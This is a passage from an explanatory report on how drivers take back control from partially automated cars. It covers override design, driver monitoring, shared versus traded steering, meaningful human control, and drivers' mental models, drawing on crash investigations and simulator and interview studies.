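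Systems differ in whether braking also returns the steering to the driver. In the experiment in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, pressing the brake pedal ended the automation at once and gave the driver the steering as well. This is easy to learn, but if a driver brakes while holding a phone in both hands, nobody is steering. Regulation 157 avoids this problem for Level 3 cars. A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its speed control and triggers a transition demand, but the system keeps steering until the driver holds the wheel.

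The driver can also override the speed with the accelerator. In BlueCruise, accelerating past 80 mph also switches the car from hands-free mode to one that requires hands on the wheel. Regulation 157 requires the off button to be protected against accidental touches, for example by requiring a double press or a long one.

If the controls are too sensitive, a driver's knee may knock the wheel and switch off the automated steering without the driver realising, but if they are too stiff, the system may push back when the driver swerves to avoid a child. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. An older UN rule on steering, Regulation 79, limits the force needed to overpower lane-keeping assistance to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Under Regulation 157, the driver's attention also matters, so the same pull on the wheel can count as an override from someone who is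 looking at the road but not from someone who has slumped against the wheel. The system may also suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

A crash in Katy, Texas, shows why someone might want a car to resist its driver. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 continued straight past the end of a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system. He then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator, and the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

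Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the software was on, and interprets the NTSB's findings as a sign that the software was not to blame. That may be right, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its findings do not explain why he pressed the pedal. If he mistook it for the brake, the car acted on an input he did not intend. A system that ignored the pedal might have saved the woman's life, but it might also prevent a driver from accelerating out of the path of a lorry. It would have to distinguish between the two situations in about a second.

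Overrides also complicate crash statistics. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators ask whether NHTSA has examined the five-second window after disengagement that Tesla uses in its safety figures. NHTSA's own reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a hurry, loses control and crashes eight seconds later, a five-second window would leave the crash out, even though people in Leeds needed much longer than eight seconds to steer steadily.

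### Not knowing which mode the car is in

A driver can only take over in time if he knows what the car is and isn't doing. Mode confusion means the driver believes the car is in one mode when it is in another. For example, he may think it is steering when it is only controlling the speed.

In the Volvo and Mercedes models that Carsten and Martens (2018) examined in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, a small steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey when the system was on but not working properly, in some cases without a sound. A driver who was watching the road, as they should, would probably miss the change and might not realise the car had stopped steering until it began to drift. Carsten and Martens also doubt that SAE levels help drivers much, because drivers want to know whether the car can change lanes or handle a roundabout, and the level does not specify this.

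Newer cars have clearer displays but also more modes. About ten minutes of data survive from a BlueCruise trip in San Antonio in 2024, ending about five and a half minutes before a fatal crash. In that time the car switched several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it went from hands-free to hands-required, and each time the driver put his hands on the wheel within two seconds, so he could evidently respond to a message on the dashboard.

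Another limit was less visible but mattered more. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for road signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns that the feature is not a collision avoidance system, but does not specifically mention this limit. The car was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a stationary Honda, whose driver died. A person who had often felt the car brake for slower traffic could reasonably have expected it to brake for the Honda too.

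### Failures without a warning

A silent failure is an automation error that occurs without warning. It is harder to handle than a takeover request because the driver has to notice the problem before taking over. In the meta-analysis, people took an average of 0.58 seconds longer to take over without a request. This probably understates the difficulty, since an average takeover time can't include people who never react.

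The same condition can cause an automated system to fail and keep it from warning the driver. If the sun blinds a camera, the software may fail to detect both the car ahead and the problem with the camera. NHTSA is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, in a probe that covers 3.2 million vehicles. In March 2026 the agency moved the probe to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions. NHTSA also knows of cases where the system never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

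Tesla has told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. The agency has not ruled that the system is defective. It is also investigating Teslas that ran red lights while using the software, another error that a driver may have to catch without an alert. Since 2016 it has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was suspected to be in use, and about two dozen deaths were reported in them, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Suspected use does not establish that the automation caused the crashes.

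Late warnings are dangerous in fog because the driver may not have room to stop. Suppose a driver can see 80 metres ahead and the car is doing 100 km/h. In the meta-analysis, people using Level 2 systems took 2.14 seconds on average to take over, during which this car would travel 59 metres. The driver would have 21 metres left to stop, and hard braking from that speed needs nearly 50. A careful driver would have slowed down long before, and an earlier warning might have led this driver to do the same.

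Watching the road is not enough for a driver to take back control well. *User-Centered Development of Interaction Concepts* (Hecht, 2023) tested short motivating messages that reminded Level 2 drivers to pay attention. In a simulator, drivers who received the messages monitored the road better but did not react better when the system failed without warning.

### When the driver has stopped watching

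The driver of a Level 2 car can override it at any moment, without waiting for a takeover request. This safeguard can work even against errors that no engineer foresaw, but only if the driver notices them. The driver in San Antonio could have braked but did not. Eight days later, a BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia also did not brake and hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both of their drivers. Neither driver's car braked on its own. The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol.

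Cars can now check whether the driver is watching the road. In the Fords, a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looked away from the road for five seconds, the car gave a visual alert, usually with a chime, followed by more urgent alerts.

Both drivers got around this system, perhaps without intending to. These were the San Antonio driver's last five seconds before the crash:

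| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The car travelled about 167 metres in that time, and he watched the road for about 33 metres of that distance. But a glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second timer, so the system classified him as attentive and gave no alert. The driver in Philadelphia was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the camera recorded a gaze at the phone as a gaze through the windshield.

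These failures show that Ford's driver monitoring was too lenient, but they do not show that monitoring cannot work. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, expects the best-rated ones to detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds out of 30. It also requires the system to reset the count only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds, and to detect a phone at the top of the wheel. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met this standard should have detected his distraction. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such standard, and the NTSB wants NHTSA to introduce one.

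Even better cameras would measure only where a driver looks, and a driver can stare at a motorway while thinking about something else. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are bad at supervising automation for long periods. Monitoring therefore makes the right to override more useful, but it can't guarantee that the driver will use it in time. If a driver ignores every alert and never looks up, Ford's system, as a last resort, brakes the car to 10 km/h or to a complete stop without waiting for the driver to take over.

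## Shared steering, switched steering and meaningful human control

A driver who takes over from the automation usually gets full control of the steering at once. Engineers can instead design a car so that the driver and the automation always steer together, with no handover. This choice affects how easily the driver can correct the car in an emergency and whether it is fair to blame the driver if the correction fails.

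### What the driver feels in the wheel

In shared control, the driver and the automation both turn the steering wheel, and the car follows the sum of the forces they apply. Engineers call this haptic shared control when the driver can feel the automation's force in the wheel. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time, and control switches when, for example, the driver pulls hard enough on the wheel.

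Engineers measure turning effort as torque, which is the force multiplied by its distance from the centre of the wheel. On a wheel with a radius of 20 cm, a torque of 1 newton metre (N m) takes a push of 5 newtons at the rim, about the weight of half a litre of water.

Suppose the automation has not detected a motorcyclist on the left and pulls the wheel left with 2 N m. The driver sees the motorcyclist and pulls right. The table shows the resulting torque, excluding the tyres' pull back towards the centre. It assumes that the traded system releases the wheel when the driver's torque exceeds 0.2 N m, the threshold that George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.

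| Driver's torque | Result in shared control | Result in traded control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 N m left | 2 N m left |
| 1 N m right | 2 − 1 = 1 N m left | 1 N m right |
| 2 N m right | 2 − 2 = 0, so the wheel stays put | 2 N m right |
| 3 N m right | 3 − 2 = 1 N m right | 3 N m right |
| 1 N m left | 2 + 1 = 3 N m left | 1 N m left |

With shared control, the driver feels the disagreement as resistance. A gentle correction of 1 N m only weakens the pull towards the motorcyclist, and the driver has to pull harder than the automation to turn the wheel the other way. With traded control, the gentle correction is enough because the automation disengages. But it also disengages when the driver pulls in the same direction as the automation, as the last row shows.

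A traded system can make the car swerve too far if it has a higher torque threshold or lets go late. If a driver applies 3 N m against a resistance of 2 N m, the net torque on the wheel is 1 N m, and it triples when the resistance disappears. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues note in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* that earlier takeover studies used this kind of abrupt switch and found that drivers needed time to stabilise the car afterwards.

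With shared control, drivers can overrule the automation only if they are stronger than it is. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) limited the automation to 5 N m so that drivers could always overpower it. The steering motor could produce 70 N m. Holding the wheel against that would take 350 newtons at the rim, about the force needed to lift 35 kilograms. The drivers' ability to overrule the car therefore depended on a limit the researchers had chosen.

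### When the driver and the car disagree

Shared control works well when the driver and the system are steering for the same path. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulated drivers who held the wheel either tensely or loosely. A relaxed driver steering alone strayed up to 0.35 m from the intended path, but only 0.25 m with a well-tuned system that had the same target path. When a tense driver's intended path conflicted with the system's, the error rose to 0.64 m. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so this error would use up most of the margin.

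The driver can be wrong. For example, he may pull out to overtake without noticing an oncoming car that the sensors have detected. If he can overpower the automation, he can do so even when its warning is correct.

Some designs estimate what the driver wants. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, proposed a lane-keeping system that estimates whether the driver and the automation are cooperating, using the torque each applies and the car's sideways speed. If the driver is changing lanes, the system can start following the new lane instead of pulling the car back into the old one. The automation simulated in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) yields to a driver who steers firmly enough and takes over when the driver's input is too weak to avoid an obstacle. This could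 help a driver who is distracted or ill. But a driver who hasn't seen an oncoming car may also steer firmly, so firm steering doesn't always mean the automation should yield.

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) describe a debate about the two designs that they held in their classes for ten years. They start from six pitfalls of automation, including that drivers can lose track of the situation or the automation mode, and can lose driving skill. Shared control should help with both, because the driver keeps steering. Simulator studies have also found that shared control reduces workload and helps drivers follow a path more accurately. But most of that evidence comes from routine driving, and drivers who are used to the guiding force may struggle if it suddenly stops or pulls the wrong way.

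### The responsibility gap

At Level 2, the driver is legally responsible even while the automation is steering. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed drivers of partially automated cars for crashes that those drivers could not reasonably have avoided. A white paper from TU Delft describes always holding the driver responsible as one-sided and unlikely to last, since people ultimately want a car in which they can read the newspaper.

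If blaming the driver is unfair, the engineers or the company may be responsible instead. But they may have been unable to foresee what software that learns from data would do in an unusual situation. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held morally responsible.

Meaningful human control is a proposal for closing this gap. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments wanted humans to keep control of decisions to kill. The principle had wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to provide one that also applies to cars. One of its examples is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a car in autonomous mode misidentified a white truck as part of the sky.

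They argue that being present, or even having some influence, does not give a human meaningful control. Someone who pushes a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information to make a real decision. Someone with more power may still not understand what the system can and cannot do. Both points apply to a Level 2 driver who has a working brake pedal but doesn't know which obstacles the car will miss.

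### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man, for example, may see a stranger in danger outside and know that he should help, but be unable to leave the house. His phobia keeps him from responding to a reason he accepts, so we blame him less than someone who couldn't be bothered to help.

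Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, the system's behaviour should change accordingly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity.

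A system can appear to track the right thing when it does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car that has braked for every vehicle it has encountered may be responding to their movement. The Ford that hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio failed in this way, although its driver surely had a reason to avoid the Honda.

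The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. That person may be responsible because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility traces back to that person.

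In San Antonio, tracing could lead to the distracted driver and to Ford's engineers, who knew about a limit that the owner's manual did not specifically mention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A driver could hardly have discovered the limit in Ford's system without approaching a stationary car at high speed.

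A car can meet both conditions without giving its user any control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the relevant person to be the driver or passenger, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also includes designers and legislators. A Cybercab that responds to the reasons of its engineers and regulators could therefore be under meaningful human control while its passenger cannot steer or brake. The concept is mainly about responsibility and does not guarantee that a passenger can influence the trip.

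### Four properties of a system under control

Engineers cannot easily turn two philosophical conditions into a car design, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that engineers can design for. Some of the examples of failure in the table come from their paper.

| Property | What it requires | How a car could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Designers define where the system can operate and what it ought to do there, and keep it within those limits | The car can drive past a school at 50 km/h when the children are leaving, and does so |
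| Compatible representations | Humans and the system have matching ideas of the task, the situation and each other's limits | The driver thinks the car is steering, while the car has left the steering to the driver |
| Ability and authority | People have the skill, time, information and permission to act on their responsibility | The car warns the driver at the very last second |
| Links to responsible humans | People can connect what the system does to decisions by humans who knew their responsibility | After a crash, nobody can find out who approved the software setting that caused it |

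The moral domain extends the operational design domain, which covers conditions such as weather and road type, to include whether a use is acceptable. A hammer can serve as a weapon, for example, but that doesn't make this use acceptable. For a car, the moral reasons might include avoiding crashes, saving time and helping older people stay independent, and these can conflict.

The third property comes with a simple rule, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier research on humans and machines:

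ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and should be responsible only for what they have authority over. The owner of a car without a steering wheel has no authority over its steering, so under this rule the owner is not responsible for a swerve. The driver of a Level 2 car has the authority to steer at any time. But if the automation fails silently and leaves half a second to react, the driver is not able to respond in time, and so is not fully responsible under the rule.

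Under the fourth property, people who make a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should later be able to trace an outcome back to the decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want companies to log all relevant decisions about design, use and policy. They admit that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

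### Is the idea too vague?

Critics have objected that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the context in which a system operates and gives designers no concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list these objections and propose the four properties in response. The properties help with the lack of guidance by giving engineers questions to ask and suggested methods for answering them, such as interviews with the people affected or software that keeps a vehicle out of certain areas.

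They do much less to make the concept precise. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of the moral domain will stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and some moral considerations cannot be quantified. They say that assessing a system requires deliberation about its context and cannot be a yes-or-no check. This is honest, but it gives regulators no threshold for approving a car.

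The vaguest part is whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open, and accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a car meets it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that current accounts also contain an ambiguity and tries to resolve it. *Human-controllable AI* points out that tracking is not value-neutral. If a man who is late for work wants his car to do 70 mph past a school, a car that does so is responding to his reasons, but not to the right ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses one solution, which is to count only the reasons that justify an action, not every reason that motivates the user.

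Human reasons also differ in kind. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, work out the tracking condition for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish moral reasons (obeying the rules), strategic ones (going home), tactical ones (overtaking) and operational ones (steering). A car can change lanes as smoothly as the driver likes and still miss the exit for her home. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes the general point that a system can respond perfectly to immediate reasons while failing on more distant ones.

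Lucas Suryana defended his doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, at Delft in June 2026. In the short propositions for debate that accompany it, he predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control", and he describes meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than an end state. This seems the most defensible way to understand the concept, but it also means that a manufacturer can claim to follow the principle without ever having to show that it has succeeded.

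### The motorcyclist experiment

If meaningful human control is to guide design, researchers need a way to tell whether one car supports it better than another. George and colleagues tried this by using the four properties to compare shared and traded control in a driving simulator in Delft.

Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers, took part. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. In each trial, they drove about 1.4 km along a rural road with one lane in each direction, which took around 103 seconds. The car kept to 50 km/h and had no pedals. All other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so the participants repeatedly had to overtake into the path of oncoming vehicles.

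After some practice, each person completed one manual trial and eight automated ones, four with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. The automation followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver. In every automated trial, this path led to a collision with a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, and the car gave no warning. George and colleagues had told the participants that the system might misdetect objects and that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely.

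In the traded mode, the automation lost its authority when the driver's torque rose above 0.2 N m. That authority began to return gradually once the torque had stayed below 0.2 N m for more than a second. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres in a second, so a driver who relaxed just after avoiding the motorcyclist would soon feel the automation pulling again.

George and colleagues recorded how fast people reacted, how hard and how often they steered, how smoothly the car moved and how far it strayed from the recorded path. They also calculated the shortest time to collision, which is how long the car and the motorcyclist would have taken to collide if neither had changed course. To measure conflict in the wheel, they multiplied the driver's torque by the automation's, and counted no conflict when both pulled the same way. If the automation pulls left with 2 N m and the driver pulls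 right with 3 N m, the product is −6, which they count as a conflict of 6.

After each automated trial, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These covered whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, whether they and the car worked together, and whether they felt responsible, safe and trusting.

### What shared control changed

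The two modes differed in four of the eight ways that George and colleagues predicted. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the modes were the same.

| Measure | Traded control, compared with shared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 longer | below 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
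| Driver's maximum torque | 0.57 higher | below 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer | below 0.001 |

With shared control, people reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. They were probably more engaged because they had been steering all along. George and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in torque conflict, the number of steering corrections, smoothness or deviation from the path.

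Some of these comparisons are less clear than they look because the study defined a reaction differently in each mode. It counted drivers as having reacted when their torque began to conflict with the automation's under shared control, but when they gained authority under traded control. It also counted every new conflict in the shared mode as a takeover, which could easily inflate the number of takeovers. Time to collision does not depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence that shared control was safer, although the difference was small.

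### Feeling understood and feeling in control

George and colleagues also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt. Only one held. The more the two torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001).

The car followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the driver did, so it did not understand anyone. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make people feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore make a car feel cooperative without making it any better at meeting the tracking condition, which requires the car to respond to the driver's reasons.

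George and colleagues also expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control (p = 0.014). They suggest that people who react late have to make a bigger correction, and so notice their own influence more. If that is right, a driver could feel most in control after nearly hitting someone. People who felt in control might also have become complacent and reacted late, but that doesn't fit the results for shared control, which had both faster reactions and higher ratings for control.

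The result may also be a coincidence. If none of the 15 links were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 0.54.

A common correction divides the significance limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a stricter limit of about 0.0033. The link between conflict and feeling understood is significant under this stricter limit, but the link between slow reactions and control is not.

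The remaining comparisons were exploratory, and George and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. In these, participants rated shared control higher on control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. Their ratings of their own responsibility were high and about equal in both modes. Since they had been told to intervene and could not change how the automation worked, people seem to readily accept responsibility for a system with serious flaws.

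Their written comments help explain the ratings. Several disliked having to readjust after an abrupt takeover, and some felt they lost control when the forces opposed their intentions. Light forces helped people understand what the car was about to do. One participant felt less responsible when shared control forced the car into certain moves, while another felt less responsible in the traded mode because they were no longer physically steering.

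The experiment was limited because its participants were young, came from a university community and faced no real danger. The controllers were also simple, and the traded mode had none of the sounds or takeover requests that a real car might use. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method and do not claim that the findings apply to drivers in general.

The failures were also unusually frequent. Participants experienced one in every automated trial, and each trial lasted less than two minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert. A real driver may go for months without a failure. And because the mistake was always the automation's, the experiment cannot show what happens when the car is right and the driver steers into danger.

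### What Tesla drivers said

Suryana and colleagues had already looked at feelings of safety and trust in real cars, using older interviews with people who drove Teslas with a test version of Full Self-Driving. Of 103 interviews, 99 were usable. A program searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task, such as braking, within 20 words of a term such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives these totals:

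| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car did what they wanted. But in 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe, the car had done something other than what they wanted. Some drivers felt safe because they could correct it. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and another braked when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Others assumed that the car's choice was better than theirs. One driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that turned out to be faster ten seconds later.

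Drivers who are ready to intervene have some actual control, though the average Level 2 driver in the takeover experiments needed more than two seconds to take over. Drivers who defer to the car because it has been right before have less control but may feel just as safe, so both groups can give the same safety rating.

The counts can't show how common either attitude is. The researchers recruited the drivers through social media, and people who volunteer to test new software are probably more enthusiastic than most. One person could also contribute several passages, and the search would have missed passages that used different words. The software has changed a great deal since then.

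### Scoring human reasons

Suryana's dissertation tries to make cars respond directly to human reasons. He interviewed experts on automated vehicles about everyday situations in which the right manoeuvre is unclear, such as overtaking a cyclist. He then translated reasons into a form that software can process and added a layer that evaluates possible paths. This layer works alongside the car's existing planning and control software, so engineers don't have to design a new controller.

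An invented example shows how such scoring could work, and where it becomes difficult. A car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The driver wants to get home, the cyclist wants plenty of room and the road authority wants cars to stay on their side of the line. Engineers give each option a score from 0 to 10 for how well it serves each party:

| Option | Driver | Cyclist | Road authority | Total |
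|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Cross the line and overtake | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |

With equal weights, the car overtakes. If the road authority's reasons count double, staying behind scores 30 and overtaking scores 24, so the car waits. The calculation is easy to inspect, which helps with tracing, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and the driver may never learn who chose them.

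Suryana proposes that operators will feel responsible during automated driving only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. Some support comes from the simulator participants, who described feeling more responsible in dangerous situations and less on a straight, quiet road. But few people would buy a car that kept them worried for the whole journey, and such a design would remove much of the comfort that automation is meant to provide.

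The framework, the simulator study, the interviews and the dissertation all come from Delft, so it would help if other groups tested the same ideas. Suryana also concludes that driving data can reveal some aspects of tracking but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. A log may record that a driver turned the wheel shortly after the car swerved towards a motorcyclist. Investigators would need interviews or company records to find out whether she knew that the car could fail to detect motorcyclists, or whether an engineer knew and accepted the risk.

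## Whether users can predict what the vehicle will do

A driver who knows that her car can fail to detect motorcyclists will look out for them and have her hands ready. This gives her more time to turn the wheel than a driver who discovers the problem only when the car moves towards a motorcyclist. Psychologists call the beliefs behind such expectations a mental model, which for a car is the user's idea of what the system can do, what it will do next and when it will need help.

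### Where expectations come from

People build a mental model of the vehicle from what they are told, what the displays show and how it behaves when they use it, and any of these can mislead them. Carsten and Martens suggest that the name "Autopilot" may have contributed to the circumstances of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. Ekman (2023), in *User trust here and now but not necessarily there and then*, uses the term "autonowashing" for developers exaggerating what their automation can do. Displays can also falsely reassure drivers, who tend to assume that a system works well once it is on and will warn them if it doesn't. Carsten and Martens note that a car often indicates that it has detected the lane markings and still drives out of the lane.

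Experience is a better guide, but it is slow to reveal rare failures. Suppose a car mishandles one roundabout in 100. The chance that a driver sees no failure in the first 50 is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

About six in ten drivers would therefore have seen no failures, and many of them would probably conclude that the car can handle roundabouts.

Carsten and Martens distinguish between surprises in which the car fails to do something the driver expected, such as moving off when the car in front does, and surprises in which it does something unexpected, such as accelerating on a motorway exit just before a bend. A missed start at a traffic light is usually only annoying, while sudden acceleration can be dangerous. Either kind of surprise can correct a driver's mistaken idea of how the car behaves, but only if she can work out what caused the surprise.

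A user's model of the vehicle can also become outdated. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Ekman, 2020) describes four phases of trust: before the first ride, while the user is learning how the car performs, after they have learned this in a particular context, and after that context changes. A commuter who has learned how her car behaves on a dry motorway may know little about how it behaves in snow.

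### From a wrong model to a wrong intervention

Carsten and Martens describe a car that takes a bend well on one trip and fails on another, because a slower car in front had reduced its speed the first time. The physics is simple. The sideways acceleration needed to follow a bend is the speed squared divided by the bend's radius. Suppose the radius is 250 metres and the system can manage 3 metres per second squared. At 80 km/h the bend requires about 2.0, but at 110 km/h it requires about 3.7. A driver could then intervene too little in this way:

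1. On several trips, a lorry ahead keeps the car at 80 km/h, and the car takes the bend smoothly.
2. The driver concludes that the car can handle this bend.
3. One evening the road is clear, and the car enters the bend at 110 km/h.
4. The system cannot turn tightly enough, and the car drifts outwards.
5. The driver waits for the car to correct itself, and steers too late.

The car followed the same rule on every trip, but the driver had no way of seeing that the rule depended on speed.

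A wrong model can also make a driver intervene too much. Suppose a car has braked several times for the shadow of a bridge:

1. The driver concludes that braking near bridges is always a mistake.
2. He gets into the habit of pressing the accelerator when it happens.
3. One day a broken-down car is standing in the shadow, and the system brakes for it correctly.
4. He overrides the braking and drives into the car.

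Carsten and Martens consider too much trust more dangerous than too little, because a distrustful driver at least watches the road. This is probably true in general, but distrust can still be dangerous if the driver has learned to overrule the car when it is right.

### Drivers' own theories

People who don't know how a system works often make up an informal explanation, or folk theory, from experience. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers about their folk theories. Twelve drove Teslas, two drove Polestars, one a Chevrolet and one a Mitsubishi. Thirteen were men, and all had owned and driven their car for at least six months. Perry and Ammari recruited them through social media, a research platform and flyers at charging stations. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes, and the researchers grouped passages from the transcripts into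 themes without a fixed list of categories.

Many of the theories were about what the car could detect. One driver thought that busy streets gave the system too much to process, so the car stopped and would not move. Another had noticed trouble on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota, and thought the system needed steady input to keep going. A Tesla driver believed that size mattered, because his car had swerved around a deer but had driven straight through large boxes and potholes. Another said that his Tesla would avoid only things that looked like cones.

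Drivers also had theories about how the car decides. One said that at complicated junctions his car would try to figure out which way to go and then commit to the wrong road. Several chose between Tesla's driving profiles by trial and error because they didn't know exactly what each profile changed.

A driver's theory can be wrong about the cause and still be useful. A driver who believed that crowds overwhelmed the system would switch it off on a busy seaside boardwalk, which is sensible whatever the software is doing. But a theory that has the cause wrong will give wrong predictions in other situations. If worn lane markings were the real problem in Montana, for example, a driver who blamed too little input would not expect trouble on a busy road with worn markings.

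Phantom braking, when a car slows sharply for no apparent reason, was especially hard for drivers to explain. One driver suspected the shadows of overpasses. Another suspected an optical illusion in the front camera but admitted that he didn't know what triggered the braking. Without a reliable explanation, drivers can't tell when to switch the system off or get ready to accelerate.

### Three experiences of a handoff

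The drivers also described what happened when control passed back to them. Perry and Ammari group these handoffs into three kinds.

Some handoffs were predictable. One Tesla driver said that her car had never handed over control without a reason and did so when it lacked the right input. She could therefore anticipate a handoff from road conditions.

Others made drivers anxious. One driver described a back-country road with a right-angle turn, where the system would switch off if it couldn't see around the corner. He said a driver who wasn't paying attention could in theory go off a cliff. Another driver's system switched off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway.

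The third kind was accidental. One driver would tap the brake by reflex as he entered a corner, which turned off the automation. He also had to keep some pressure on the wheel to show that he was present, but if he flinched and gripped it, he took control unintentionally. Drivers who don't notice such a change can experience mode confusion, as can drivers of cars with unclear displays.

The interviews show the range of theories but not how common they are among drivers. Participants may have misremembered what happened, and most were male and most drove Teslas. Perry and Ammari couldn't compare most of the accounts with the cars' records. Only one participant shared her Tesla's logs, which she could get because California gives residents the right to request their data.

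### What a display can show

A display could spare drivers some of this guesswork by showing what the car has detected, what it plans to do and how sure it is. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the first two kinds of information with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car.

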